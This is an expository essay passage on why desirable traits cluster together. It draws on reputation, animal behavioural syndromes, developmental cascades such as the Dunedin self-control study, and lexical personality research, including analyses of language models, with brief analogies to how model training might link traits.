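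Partner choice could then strengthen the correlation. If observers notice that impatient people are unreliable in several ways, they have good reason to generalise from one lapse, so each lapse does more harm to a person's reputation. People with much to lose will become more careful in every domain where others might be watching, while those who care little about the future may not change. This can happen through learning in a single lifetime, without people inheriting good traits as a package.

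Reputation can link good traits in this way only if people depend on partners who can leave, and those partners learn how people behave in one domain and use it to judge them in others. People must also differ in something that affects their conduct in several domains. Separate mechanisms can become correlated without observers if a common influence affects their settings.

A language model has no future partnerships of its own to protect. In training, a grader who marks down a false answer and then judges the next one only on its merits is like a businessperson who ignores a partner's cheating at cards. A developer who withdraws a whole model because it lies in one kind of task comes closer to partner choice, but the model's training is already over, so the decision can affect only its successors.

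## Correlated behaviours in animals

Animals have correlated traits too, even though they receive no moral teaching and read no descriptions of character. When different behaviours are correlated across the individuals in a population, biologists call the correlation a behavioural syndrome. In many species, for example, the individuals that attack rivals most readily also take the most risks near predators. Researchers can study the causes of such correlations in ways that would be unethical with people, such as selective breeding or letting predators eat some of the animals.

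*Behavioral syndromes* (Sih, Bell and Johnson, 2004) explains that in a syndrome, individuals can change their behaviour but keep their rank relative to one another. All of them may become more cautious when a predator is near, but the boldest in safety are still the boldest in danger. This consistency can be harmful. Salamander larvae that are more active when no predator is around grow faster, but they also tend to be more active when they can smell a sunfish, and sunfish eat more of the active ones. A perfectly flexible larva would feed busily in safety and hide in danger, so biologists want to know why evolution hasn't separated the two behaviours.

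### Boldness and aggression in sticklebacks

The three-spined stickleback is a small fish whose males defend nesting territories. A biologist can count how often a fish bites an intruder and, in a separate test, measure how soon it resumes feeding after a simulated predator attack. If the fish that bite most also resume feeding soonest, the population has a boldness–aggression syndrome. Felicity Huntingford reported such a link in 1976. According to Sih and colleagues, she suspected that sex hormones influenced both behaviours.

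Later studies found the syndrome in some stickleback populations but not in others. In 2007, Niels Dingemanse and colleagues compared twelve populations. According to *Predation risk shapes among- and within-individual variation in behavior* (2026), they found syndromes only in ponds with predators. The comparison can't show whether those populations evolved the correlation over many generations or whether each fish acquired it by living with predators.

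Alison Bell and Andrew Sih studied this question in an experiment published the same year. They measured boldness and aggression in individual sticklebacks, exposed the fish to live trout that could eat them, and tested the survivors again. The two traits had been uncorrelated before, but Smith and Blumstein (2012) report that exposure to predation produced the syndrome.

Trout could do this by eating some fish or by changing the others. Take 100 hypothetical fish, with 25 in each of four groups: bold and aggressive, bold and peaceful, shy and aggressive, shy and peaceful. The correlation is zero. If trout eat 5 fish from each of the two matched groups (bold and aggressive, shy and peaceful) and 15 from each of the other two, the survivors number 20, 10, 10 and 20. The correlation is now

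(20 × 20 − 10 × 10) ÷ (30 × 30) = .33

although no fish has changed its behaviour. Alternatively, the trout might eat nobody but frighten the fish, so that 16 of them move from the mismatched groups to the matched ones. The groups then number 33, 17, 17 and 33, and the correlation is .32.

The survivors' scores from before the exposure separate these two effects. If selective deaths produced the correlation, it will already be present in those scores, but if changed behaviour produced it, it will appear only in the later ones. Bell and Sih concluded that both had contributed. The difference matters because selective deaths can alter the next generation only if the traits are heritable, whereas changed behaviour can create a syndrome within one lifetime without any genetic change.

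Sih, Bell and Johnson had earlier suggested that meeting a predator might instead break up an existing correlation. Evidence from other species is also mixed. Poison frog tadpoles that moved more in a new environment left their shelter sooner, and this correlation did not differ significantly between tadpoles with and without experience of predators. *Predation risk shapes among- and within-individual variation in behavior* suggests that generations of heavy predation may already have built the syndrome into this population. *Population, sex and body size*, a study of wild zebrafish, found a link between activity and boldness in only two of four populations, both from places with few predators. In those two populations, the more active fish were less inclined to inspect a predator. Predators can evidently create a syndrome, but predation alone is not enough to predict which populations have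 one.

### Shared causes or favoured combinations

Sih and colleagues contrast two explanations for behavioural syndromes. According to the constraint view, one hormone or gene affects several behaviours, so evolution can't easily change one of them without changing the rest. According to the adaptive view, selection favours certain combinations of behaviours and will eventually break up any harmful combination.

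The two views make different predictions. If a shared mechanism forces boldness and aggression together, as the constraint view holds, the correlation should appear in every population of the species, and populations that are bolder on average should also be more aggressive on average. If selection favours different combinations in different places, neither pattern has to appear. Sih and colleagues cite Bell's doctoral work on sticklebacks, which counted against the constraint view on both points. The correlation varied between populations, and the relationship between population averages differed from the one among individuals.

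Some evidence also supports constraint. In fruit flies, a gene called *for* links how larvae search for food, how they defend themselves against parasites, and how they feed as adults. Some female fishing spiders attack every male that courts them and so never mate, and it is hard to see how this could be an advantage in itself. One hypothesis is that selection made young females voracious because food was scarce, and that adults can't switch this voracity off when a male courts them.

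Shared genes can slow evolution without stopping it. Dochtermann and Dingemanse (2013), in *Behavioral syndromes as evolutionary constraints*, pooled estimates of the genetic correlations among behaviours and calculated that syndromes reduce the potential response to selection by 33% on average. Several weak correlations can produce a reduction this large. If one behaviour is to change while another stays the same, a genetic correlation of *r* between them removes a share *r*² of the genetic variance available to selection. A correlation of .3 removes only 9%, but correlations of .3 with each of four other behaviours remove 36% if those four are uncorrelated with each other and all stay the same.

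The constraint can also evolve. If a hormone makes fish both aggressive and reckless, and recklessness is fatal in their pond, selection will favour any genetic variant that weakens the hormone's effect on how the fish respond to predators. The two views are therefore compatible, since a shared mechanism may explain why a correlation exists today and selection may explain why it differs between populations.

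### Breeding for one trait

A more direct way to test whether animals inherit two behaviours together is to breed for one and see whether the other changes. Dutch researchers did this with great tits, common European songbirds that differ in how quickly they explore an unfamiliar room. Fast explorers also tend to be more aggressive, less wary of new objects and more likely to form routines. After four generations of selective breeding, one line was fast and bold and the other slow and shy. The lines also differed in their hormones and in how they reacted to losing a fight.

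A breeding experiment like this is closer to an intervention than a correlation is, because the breeders changed one trait on purpose and others followed. But they changed a lineage rather than an individual bird, so the result doesn't show that teaching a shy great tit to explore would make it aggressive. The result also fits both views of behavioural syndromes, since a genetic correlation could come from a shared mechanism or from past selection for the combination. In the wild, fast explorers did better in years of intense competition and slow explorers did better when competition was relaxed, which may be why both types persist.

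A more famous experiment began in Siberia in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started breeding farm foxes for tameness towards people. Later generations sought human contact much as dogs do, and their stress hormones fell. Some foxes also had white patches, floppy ears or curly tails, which nobody had selected for. Many biologists thought this demonstrated the domestication syndrome, a set of traits that supposedly appear together in domestic mammals, including tameness, patchy coats, floppy ears and short faces. One proposed cause involves the neural crest, a group of embryonic cells that gives rise to pigment cells, parts of the face and part of the adrenal glands, which produce stress hormones. Selection for tameness might weaken these cells and so change everything that develops from them.

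Kathryn Lord, Greger Larson and colleagues challenged this account in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020). They traced Belyaev's foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the nineteenth century, and found that white patches and some other traits were older than the experiment. Rare traits can become common by chance when a population descends from a few founders. Lord and colleagues also pointed out that researchers disagree about which traits belong to the syndrome, and that few domestic species are known to have the full set. Defenders replied that selection for tameness could still have made the traits more common, even if it didn't create them.

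This dispute is mostly about the foxes' ears and coats. Hardly anyone doubts that selection made them tamer, or that their fear and aggression towards people declined together. But tameness means being neither fearful nor aggressive, so the joint decline is less surprising than a link between tameness and floppy ears would have been.

### How strong the correlations are

Behavioural syndromes are usually weaker than the famous cases suggest. Garamszegi, Markó and Herczeg (2012), in *A meta-analysis of correlated behaviours with implications for behavioural syndromes*, pooled 105 estimates of the correlations among activity, aggression, exploration and risk-taking in more than 50 vertebrate species. The average correlation was .26, or .20 after correcting for studies that probably went unpublished because they found nothing. That is about as weak as the correlation between two of Hartshorne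 and May's honesty tests.

As with the honesty tests, part of the weakness may come from measurement, because most studies test each animal only once per behaviour. Garamszegi and colleagues split the observed correlation into a part that comes from lasting differences between individuals and a part that comes from changes within them. If both behaviours have the same repeatability *R*, meaning the share of the variance that reflects lasting differences, the formula is

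observed correlation = *R* × (correlation between individuals) + (1 − *R*) × (correlation within individuals)

Repeatability averaged about .48. If day-to-day changes in the two behaviours are unrelated, an observed correlation of .20 implies a correlation of about .42 between the animals' lasting tendencies. But the .20 could also arise with no lasting link, if the day-to-day changes had a correlation of .38 within individuals. For example, hunger might make fish both bolder and more aggressive, and some fish might have been hungry on the day of the tests. The observed correlations were higher for more repeatable behaviours, which suggests that lasting differences contribute more than day-to-day changes, though Garamszegi and colleagues could not separate the two contributions directly.

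The results also varied widely within species, from .04 to .81 in eight populations of three-spined sticklebacks and from −.22 to .57 in five populations of great tits. Small samples explain some of this variation. The average study tested about 45 animals, but Garamszegi and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a correlation of .20 would take at least 198. Yet by the usual formula, chance accounts for only about a third of the variation across all 105 estimates. Some of the rest may reflect differences in method, since correlations were stronger when researchers ran both tests in the same place.

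Correlations can also change within a single population. *Among-year variation in the repeatability, within- and between-individual, and phenotypic correlations* reports an eight-year study of wild collared flycatchers in which one behavioural correlation was positive in some years and negative in others. According to *Personality over ontogeny in zebra finches*, individual traits were fairly consistent over the birds' lives, but the correlations among those traits were not. By contrast, Smith and Blumstein describe a stickleback population with many predators in which the fish's behaviour fluctuated as they grew up but the correlations held steady.

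Biologists have also looked for a broader cluster of traits, the pace-of-life syndrome, which extends the fast–slow continuum to the behaviour of individual animals. Fast-living individuals should, for instance, take more risks. Royauté, Berdal and colleagues (2018), in *Paceless life?*, combined 179 estimates of how behaviour correlates with growth, lifespan, metabolism and similar traits, counting a correlation as positive if it went in the predicted direction. The average correlation was .06, with a margin of error from −.01 to .14. It was .23 in invertebrates but only .02 in vertebrates. Genetic correlations averaged −.09, slightly opposite to the prediction.

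Growth rate and hormone levels correlated somewhat more strongly with behaviour, averaging .23 and .18, but these comparisons were exploratory and drew on few studies. Royauté and colleagues found no sign that missing studies had biased the overall result. So even in animals, where researchers can measure growth and metabolism directly instead of relying on questionnaires, there is little evidence that a general pace of life links different behaviours.

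### Without language, and without a fixed pattern

Traits can correlate without language. In some ponds, bolder sticklebacks, which have no language, are also more aggressive. Human traits could therefore covary even if people had never described one another's characters. This doesn't rule out that language could produce correlated traits by itself.

Animals with similar nervous systems can differ in which traits go together. Sticklebacks from two lakes have much the same kind of brain but can have different syndromes, and in Bell and Sih's experiment the pattern changed within the lives of individual fish. The sceptics are right that genes and selection can make traits covary, but which traits do so also depends on what has happened to a population and its members. A particular cluster is therefore not simply a by-product of being an animal.

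Animal studies offer less guidance about the traits that matter most in the debate over language models. Biologists mostly measure activity, boldness and aggression, and have no measure that corresponds closely to honesty. Their closest measure to kindness is sociability, a tendency to stay near others. Lacasse and Aubin-Horth (2014), in *Population-dependent conflict between individual sociability and aggressiveness*, found that more aggressive sticklebacks were less sociable in one population but found no such link in another.

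## How early self-control can spread into many adult outcomes

Traits can also become correlated as people grow up, when an early trait or event changes later ones, which change others in turn. This process is called a developmental cascade, an idea the psychologists Ann Masten and Dante Cicchetti set out in 2010. *A Developmental Framework for Embodiment Research* summarises their view that effects can spread from one area of a child's life to another, and even to the next generation. *Positive developmental cascades* compares the process to a snowball rolling downhill, and notes that both improvements and problems can build up this way.

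### From the classroom to the courts

A boy who often acts before he thinks may disrupt lessons and fall behind at school, and his classmates may tire of him. He may then make friends with other boys in trouble, who offer him cigarettes and cannabis at thirteen. He may leave school without qualifications, earn little, borrow money, and be convicted of theft by twenty-five. If many lives go this way, drug use, debt and crime will be correlated among adults, even if no gene affects all three directly. *Testing for Within × Within and Between × Within Moderation* describes a similar chain, in which conduct problems harm a child's friendships and schoolwork, which lowers self-esteem and leads to emotional problems.

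But a single long chain can't produce much correlation. Suppose a change of one standard deviation at each step changes the next step by .4 standard deviations. After five steps, the effect is .4⁵, or about .01. Three separate routes of two steps each would produce 3 × .4², or .48. A cascade therefore needs many short routes to have a large effect. *The Utility of Machine Learning-Enhanced Developmental Cascade Models in Prevention Science* reports that single risk factors usually have small effects, which can add up to a substantial one.

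### A thousand children in Dunedin

The best-known evidence comes from a study of 1,037 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, between April 1972 and March 1973. *A gradient of childhood self-control predicts health, wealth, and public safety* (Moffitt, Arseneault and colleagues, 2011) compared their self-control as children with how they were doing at age 32. Of those still living at that age, 96% took part.

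Every child loses control at times, so the researchers combined nine measures from ages 3 to 11. Examiners rated the children's behaviour during testing at ages 3 and 5, parents and teachers later filled in questionnaires, and the children described themselves at 11. The measures covered impulsiveness, restlessness, inattention, lack of persistence and impulsive aggression.

Children with low self-control scores grew up to have worse physical health, more dependence on tobacco, alcohol and other drugs, more money problems and more criminal convictions. According to the British Psychological Society, 43% of those with the lowest self-control had a conviction, compared with 13% of those with the highest. Outcomes improved with self-control across the whole range, so children with very good self-control did better than those who were only above average.

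Poorer children and those with lower IQ scores tend to have less self-control, but the differences remained after the researchers allowed for IQ and social class. In her 2012 lecture *Children's Self-Control and the Health and Wealth of their Nation*, Terrie Moffitt added that the gradient looked the same among girls, children from high-income families, and children without attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Experts also watched videotapes of study members with their three-year-olds. Knowing nothing else about the study members, they rated those who had lacked self-control in childhood as less warm and sensitive parents.

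Some of these links may only reflect the same trait persisting into adulthood. The childhood score includes impulsive aggression, so if an aggressive boy becomes a violent man, the score will predict his conviction even if nothing has spread from one trait to another. Persistence is less likely to explain the links with savings or gum disease.

The evidence on adolescence is a more direct test of a cascade. Children with low self-control were more likely to start smoking, become teenage parents or leave school without a qualification. These mistakes explained part of their poor adult outcomes, according to Duke University's summary of the study. But even among people who had made none of the three, those who had lacked self-control as children did worse at 32. These findings could reflect a cascade with several routes, or a lasting lack of self-control that leads to both smoking at fifteen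 and overspending at thirty, without the smoking causing the overspending.

### Twins with different self-control

The researchers also compared twins within about 500 British pairs. Twins in one home have the same parents, income and neighbourhood, so none of these can explain why one does worse than the other. At twelve, the twin who had less self-control at five was more likely to smoke, do badly at school and behave antisocially. Moffitt reports that differences in birth weight or IQ did not explain this.

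But the twins were fraternal, so they also differed genetically. Suppose self-control and smoking each have a heritability of .5 and a genetic correlation of .6, with no other shared causes and no effect on each other. They will correlate at .30 across the population. If we subtract one fraternal twin's scores from the other's, the differences in self-control and smoking will still correlate at .20. For identical twins, the differences would not correlate at all. The British comparison is therefore good evidence against the family home as the whole explanation, but much weaker evidence against shared genes.

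### Ageing by 45

*Childhood self-control forecasts the pace of midlife aging* (Richmond-Rakerd, Caspi and colleagues, 2021) followed the Dunedin group to age 45. The researchers tracked 19 signs of bodily decline from age 26, including blood pressure, lung function and gum health. They also scanned participants' brains, measured how fast they walked, and asked strangers to guess participants' ages from photographs. Childhood self-control correlated at −.35 with a combined measure of ageing, or −.20 after adjusting for IQ and social class. The links with the two brain measures were no longer statistically significant after these adjustments.

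An independent check gave weaker results. *Self-control is associated with health-relevant disparities in buccal DNA-methylation measures* estimated biological age from chemical marks on DNA in 333 German participants. Two of the three estimates were higher in people with less self-control, but neither link was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

Self-control also changed a good deal between childhood and midlife. The correlation between the two was only .33, compared with .77 for height. When Richmond-Rakerd and colleagues analysed childhood and adult self-control together, adult self-control was more closely related to how people were doing at 45. But they measured adult self-control at 38 and 45, so good health and secure finances may have made it easier. They accept that their study can identify childhood self-control as an indicator of better ageing,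 but not necessarily as a cause.

Their correlations also allow a rough estimate of how much early self-control contributes to the clustering of adult outcomes. Slower ageing and being financially prepared for old age correlated at .45. Childhood self-control correlated at .34 with slower ageing and .31 with financial preparedness. If it affected each separately, it would make them correlate at .34 × .31, or about .11, which is less than a quarter of the observed figure. Even this estimate is probably too high, because it assumes both correlations are entirely causal. *Life-Course Persistent Antisocial Behavior and Accelerated Biological Aging* reports that early problems with self-control did not explain why persistently antisocial people aged faster.

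### Traits that help each other grow

Some of the remaining correlation could arise because the outcomes affect each other. Illness can lead to job loss, and debt can make it harder to stay well. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) applies this idea to mental abilities. People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on the others, and many psychologists attribute this to a general factor, *g*. The paper proposes instead that abilities start out unrelated and help each other develop. For instance, a better memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, which in turn help people use their memory better.

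Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be a child's levels of two abilities. Each has its own limit, *K*₁ or *K*₂, which it would reach without help, and *m* is the strength of the help. The first ability grows at the rate

*a* × *x*₁ × (*K*₁ + *m x*₂ − *x*₁) ÷ *K*₁

where *a* sets the speed. The second follows the same rule with the subscripts swapped. Growth stops when the term in brackets reaches zero, which gives

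*x*₁ = *K*₁ + *m x*₂ and *x*₂ = *K*₂ + *m x*₁

Substituting each equation into the other gives the final levels in terms of the limits alone:

*x*₁ = (*K*₁ + *m K*₂) ÷ (1 − *m*²) and *x*₂ = (*K*₂ + *m K*₁) ÷ (1 − *m*²)

If both limits are 10 and *m* is .2, both abilities reach 12.5. Raising only *K*₁ to 12 brings the first to 14.6 and the second to 12.9, so part of the advantage spreads to the second ability.

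Now suppose the limits vary from child to child with the same variance and are unrelated to each other. Both final levels depend on both limits. Leaving out the shared divisor, their covariance is 2*m* times the variance of a limit, and the variance of each level is 1 + *m*² times it. The correlation is therefore

2*m* ÷ (1 + *m*²)

For *m* = .2 this is .4 ÷ 1.04, or .38. Two unrelated traits have acquired a moderate correlation without any common cause.

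When there are many abilities, they can correlate strongly even if each helps the others only a little. If the strength of that help, *m*, is .05, two abilities correlate at only .10. But when van der Maas and colleagues simulated sixteen abilities that all helped each other at that strength, the correlations were close to .5 and a single factor fitted them well. Making the help stronger within groups of four abilities than between them produced four narrower, correlated factors. The result also held when a minority of the effects were harmful, as when practising one skill takes time from another.

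Some versions of the mutual-help model predict exactly the same correlations as a model with one common factor, so no analysis of test scores from a single age could tell them apart. But if someone improved one ability, the mutual-help model predicts that the others would improve too, while the common-factor model predicts that they would stay the same.

The model is about intelligence and may not apply equally well to character. Its best-known prediction is that correlations grow during development. *Cohort Profile*, which describes a long-running study of children in Zurich, reports that the p factor, the general factor behind different mental problems, stayed about equally strong from age 7 to 15, contrary to this prediction of the mutual-help model. But in the model, correlations stop growing once the traits settle, so the finding doesn't rule out mutual help before age 7.

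### Genes and families as rival explanations

Yayouk Willems and colleagues pooled twin studies in 2019 and estimated the heritability of self-control at about 60%. If the same genes also affect health and earnings, the Dunedin gradient could appear without any cascade.

Heritability doesn't refute a cascade either. In the example above, if genes alone determined the two limits, both traits would be fully heritable and their genetic correlation would be .38, even though no variant affected both limits. As with worry and irritability, variants that affect one trait also affect whatever that trait influences.

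The family is another possible common cause. In *Disentangling the Influence of Socioeconomic Risks on Children's Early Self‐Control*, Ng‐Knight and Schoon (2016) studied 18,552 British children and found that several kinds of disadvantage, including low parental education, were separately linked to poorer self-control. Adjusting for social class based on parents' occupations, as the Dunedin study did, may miss some of these differences. The twin comparison handles this problem better.

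### The marshmallow test

The marshmallow test, devised by the psychologist Walter Mischel, once seemed to show that self-control at age four had large effects later in life. In the test, an adult leaves a child alone with a treat and promises more if the child waits. Among children from a preschool at Stanford University, those who waited longer had higher scores years later on the SAT, an American university entrance test. The correlation was .57 for mathematics, but with only 35 children, the margin of error runs from about .29 to .76.

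In *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test*, Watts, Duncan and Quan (2018) repeated the comparison with 918 American children, focusing on the 552 whose mothers had not completed college. Among these children, each extra minute of waiting predicted school achievement about a tenth of a standard deviation higher at 15. That link was half as strong as in the original studies, and it shrank by two thirds after they controlled for family background, home environment and early mental ability. Most of the link came from the difference between children who waited at least 20 seconds and those who didn't. Links with behaviour at 15 were much smaller and rarely statistically significant.

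These adjustments may go too far. If self-control helps a toddler to learn, early mental ability is partly a result of self-control, and adjusting for it removes some of the real effect. The shortened test also stopped after seven minutes, when 55% of the children were still waiting, so it couldn't distinguish among the most patient. Other researchers later reanalysed the same data using a preregistered plan and found a link between waiting and later behaviour problems. But a 2024 study by Jessica Sperber, Watts and colleagues followed the children to age 26 and found that the test did not reliably predict how they were doing as adults.

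The weak results don't directly contradict the Dunedin findings. A single afternoon's test is a noisy measure of a lasting trait, as one honesty test was in Hartshorne and May's study, whereas the Dunedin score draws on many observations over eight years. But the weak results do count against the idea that the ability to wait for a treat itself changes how a child's life turns out. Watts told the Association for Psychological Science that training children to wait, without changing broader abilities, would probably have very small effects later.

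### Following change within each child

Researchers can also look for a cascade by comparing each child with himself, since differences between children may not match the changes within any one of them. Some statistical models separate each child's usual level from the ups and downs around it. If a boy usually scores 10 for conduct problems but scores 12 one year, researchers can use these models to test whether he is more anxious than usual the next year.

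Older methods mixed the two, and few studies of cascades have separated them properly. The Zurich study did, and *Cohort Profile* reports that behaviour problems such as aggression led to later anxiety and depression within the same children until adolescence. This is some of the better evidence that a cascade occurs, because a stable cause such as genes or social class can't easily explain why a child's anxiety rises after a year of behaving worse than usual. A temporary cause still could, since a child whose parents divorced might misbehave at once and become anxious later.

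These models can also miss a cascade. If Tom's poor self-control at age three had already lowered his standing with teachers and classmates by age seven, when the Zurich measurements began, the model would count that lower standing as part of his usual level. So these models are better at finding effects that unfold over a year or two than effects that begin in early childhood and last.

### Changing one link

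The clearest evidence would come from improving self-control in randomly chosen children and following them for decades. If the effects cascade, self-control should improve first, then schoolwork and friendships, and only later should debts and convictions fall. If the traits instead share a common cause, training self-control alone would leave the other outcomes unchanged. Researchers could also intervene in the middle of the chain. If leaving school is a link, helping impulsive teenagers stay in school should reduce their later debts, even if they remain just as impulsive.

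Trials so far are somewhat encouraging. In the Good Behavior Game, young pupils work in teams that win rewards for keeping the rules. Psychiatric News reports that boys who played it in their first year of school, particularly the most aggressive ones, had fewer problems such as antisocial behaviour as young men. But the game also makes the whole classroom calmer, so the benefit may not have come from each boy's own self-control. In 2011 Moffitt told National Geographic that the decisive answer on self-control training was "not in yet". She said many studies had lost a large share of their participants or had assessors who knew which children had received the training.

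The link between childhood self-control and adult outcomes is well supported, and differences between families don't fully explain it. It is uncertain how much of the link is a cascade, because genes and self-control that persists into adulthood could account for a large part. Based on the Dunedin figures, early self-control would explain only a minority of the correlation between adult outcomes, even if the whole link were a cascade.

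A cascade requires a learner, with or without genes, that keeps learning and whose current behaviour affects what it learns or experiences next. During pretraining, a language model's predictions don't affect which passages it sees, so its early habits can't lead it to worse material the way the boy's led him into bad company. Fine-tuning is closer to his situation when the model writes its own answers for grading, because an early habit affects which answers it produces and therefore which ones the grader can reward. Even when the training text is fixed, skills can help each other develop if learning one makes another easier to learn.

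## How language records which traits go together

A language model learns about people from what they write, and people write a great deal about character. If kind people are more often honest, a model could learn this from text without sharing any of the causes that make it true. Psychologists have used language to study traits for more than a century. Recent work finds that text reflects much of how traits cluster in people, mixed with patterns that come from word meanings and storytelling habits.

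### Words for the differences that matter

In 1884 Francis Galton searched a thesaurus for words about character and estimated that there were at least a thousand. He noted that each had its own shade of meaning but shared much of its meaning with others. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert worked through a large dictionary and listed nearly 18,000 words that can distinguish one person from another.

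Later psychologists, notably Lewis Goldberg, built on the idea behind such lists, the lexical hypothesis that people coin words for the differences that matter to them, and more words for those that matter most. According to Wood et al. (2020), these differences matter because recognising other people's traits helps us decide how to deal with them. For example, words like "truthful", "sly" and "crooked" are useful to anyone choosing a business partner.

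The lexical hypothesis explains which traits have names, not which traits go together. English would need words for honesty and kindness even if the two were unrelated. To find the correlations, psychologists ask people to describe someone using these words, then look for factors in the answers.

In 1996, Gerard Saucier and Goldberg collected 899 descriptions from 583 people, who used 435 familiar adjectives to describe themselves and people they knew. People described as "fearful", for example, also tended to be described as "cowardly" and "fretful". Five factors summarised these correlations, and they were the same Big Five that Goldberg had already found in other sets of English adjectives. They accounted for only 22% of the variance, partly because an answer about a single word is a noisy measure.

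### What changes between languages

Psychologists have repeated such studies in other languages, starting from each language's own vocabulary instead of translating English words. Saucier (2009), in *What Are the Most Important Dimensions of Personality?*, reviewed results for 16 languages. The Big Five appeared most reliably in Germanic and Slavic languages such as Dutch, German, Czech and Polish. In Italian, Hungarian and Greek, the factor closest to openness did not appear where expected. In Chinese, the match with the Big Five was marginal for self-descriptions and poor for descriptions of others.

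The factors also depend on which words researchers choose. When researchers added strongly evaluative words such as "impressive" and "disgusting", the first five factors were no longer the Big Five. Saucier (2008) used a wider selection of words in seven languages and found six recurring factors. Other studies of European and Asian languages led to the six factors of HEXACO, which treats honesty separately.

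Two factors recur more widely than five or six. One contrasts active, brave and lively with timid and shy, and the other groups honest, kind, generous, responsible and unselfish. In *A Basic Bivariate Structure of Personality Attributes Evident Across Nine Languages*, Saucier, Thalmayer and colleagues found both factors in languages as different as Chinese, Turkish and Maasai. *Personality Structure in East and West Africa*, a study of Maasai and of Supyire, a language of Mali, also found them, but its solutions with three, five or six factors did not match the standard models. The Supyire sample was small, with 115 people describing 227 others.

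Honesty, kindness and diligence group together in very different languages, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes that good traits come as a set, though bravery belongs mostly to the other factor.

If researchers keep only one factor, it contrasts desirable qualities of every kind with undesirable ones. Saucier points out that a good–bad dimension also comes first when people judge all sorts of objects, and that young children rely on it before they learn finer distinctions, so some of the contrast must come from the people judging. For example, someone who likes a colleague may call him honest, clever and tidy without having seen his desk. The contrast may also partly reflect real differences, if some people are better all round.

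### Finding the pattern without raters

In *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, Cutler and Condon (2022) looked for the same structure in language models, mainly Microsoft's DeBERTa, which was trained on text that included Wikipedia, about 11,000 books and many web pages. They gave it a sentence about what someone's friends say of his personality, which contained two blanks followed by one of the 435 adjectives. The model represents each blank as a list of 1,024 numbers and uses the list to calculate which words might fit. If "kind" and "generous" produce similar lists, similar words could fill the blanks before them.

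Cutler and Condon correlated the lists for all 94,395 pairs of adjectives and extracted factors, treating the 1,024 numbers in each list as if they were ratings from different people. They then compared each factor with its human counterpart using a congruence coefficient, which is 1 for identical lists. The coefficient is the sum of the products of matching numbers in two lists, divided by the product of their lengths. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each length is √(3² + 4²), or 5, so the coefficient is 24 ÷ 25, or .96.

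The first three factors had coefficients of .89, .79 and .79. By the paper's rule of thumb, .85 to .94 means fair similarity, so only the first factor qualifies. It resembles agreeableness but is broader, because "intelligent" loads on it at .77, almost as high as "sincere", "generous" and "kind", which all load at about .8. The other two resemble extraversion and conscientiousness. Neuroticism and openness barely appeared in DeBERTa, and none of the 17 other models recovered them as distinct factors. Both traits are well established in people, so this way of analysing text misses part of the human pattern.

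Three quarters of the pairs had correlations with the same sign in the model as in the human ratings. The paper's discussion reports about 96% agreement among pairs whose human correlations were statistically significant, but this seems to be a mistake. The disagreements among significant pairs amount to 4.5% of *all* pairs, and the reported median implies that fewer than half of the pairs were significant, so agreement among the significant pairs must be below 91%, which is still high.

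The model's correlations were also much stronger, averaging .25 in absolute value compared with .09 in the ratings. Cutler and Condon attribute the difference to noise in people's answers, though overlap between word meanings could also contribute. The two averages aren't strictly comparable, because the ratings were correlated across people and the model's correlations were calculated across its internal numbers.

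The pattern also depends on the model's training. A model trained on health records matched the human factors poorly, and one trained to flag abusive comments yielded only one dimension.

### Predicting answers from wording

Questionnaire items are whole sentences, which carry more information than single adjectives. In *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*, Hommel and Arslan (2025) started with a model that turns a sentence into 768 numbers. They measured how similar two sentences are with the formula used for the congruence coefficient.

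Before further training, the model's similarity scores were a poor guide to how people's answers correlate. Across 87,153 pairs of items, the scores correlated at only .19 with the correlations in people's answers. The scores reflected whether two items were about the same subject more than whether they described the same or opposite tendencies. For example, "I am the life of the party" scored about as similar to "I make friends easily" (.32) as to "I keep in the background" (.35), since all three are about being with other people.

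Hommel and Arslan then fine-tuned the model, first on sentences that contradict each other and then on about 74,000 pairs of items with known human correlations. On the same 87,153 pairs, none of whose items had appeared in training, its predictions now correlated at .71 with the human correlations. For a preregistered test, they collected new answers from 387 people to 246 items about work, morality, depression and other subjects. Across the 30,135 pairs of these items, the fine-tuned model's predictions correlated at .59 with the human correlations, compared with .33 for the original model. For whole scales, the correlation was .84, compared with .50.

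These results show that a model that has seen many human examples can predict well from wording how people's answers will correlate. They are weaker evidence of what a model learns from ordinary pretraining. The original model's .19 and .33 are better measures of that, though probably too low, since comparing lists of numbers is a crude way to extract what a model has learned. Even the fine-tuned model predicted too many positive correlations, at 67% of pairs when the true share was 59%.

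*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) uses questionnaire items to find a direction inside the model for each Big Five trait. These directions also separate adjectives from opposite ends of each trait. However, *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits* (2025) reports that clusters made from 2,818 adjectives described the language of online communities less well than the Big Five did. A model may therefore contain information about traits that simple clustering doesn't reveal.

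### Patterns that come from meaning

Correlated traits can enter text in at least three ways: through descriptions of real people, overlap in the meanings of words, and writers' own traits. Overlap in meaning is the hardest to rule out.

In the 1970s the anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade argued that personality ratings largely reflect the raters' sense of which words mean similar things. On an island where kind people were no more honest than anyone else, people would still use "kind" and "considerate" in the same sentences, because the words mean nearly the same. They would also use "kind" and "honest" in similar places, such as letters of recommendation, because both are praise. A model trained on the islanders' writing could therefore associate kindness with honesty even though the two are unrelated there.

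Cutler and Condon accept that the structure in ratings is mostly semantic, but they don't see this as an objection because, on the lexical hypothesis, language has come to reflect real differences between people. The hypothesis reasonably explains why a trait has a name. It is less convincing as an explanation of correlations, because "kind" and "considerate" have similar meanings and would go together whatever people were like.

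Overlap in the meanings of trait words can't fully explain why human traits go together. People who cooperate in one economic game tend to cooperate in others, and that correlation is between choices, not words. But the overlap probably makes the links between traits look stronger in text than they are in people. *When Can Text Embeddings Replace Item Calibration?* (2026) found that the vectors representing different personality traits were nearly parallel, as if the traits were almost the same.

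### Descriptions of real people

Obituaries, court reports and complaints about former flatmates often mention several traits of one person. If liars are cruel more often than other people, passages about liars will mention cruelty more often, and a model that learns this pattern will predict those passages better.

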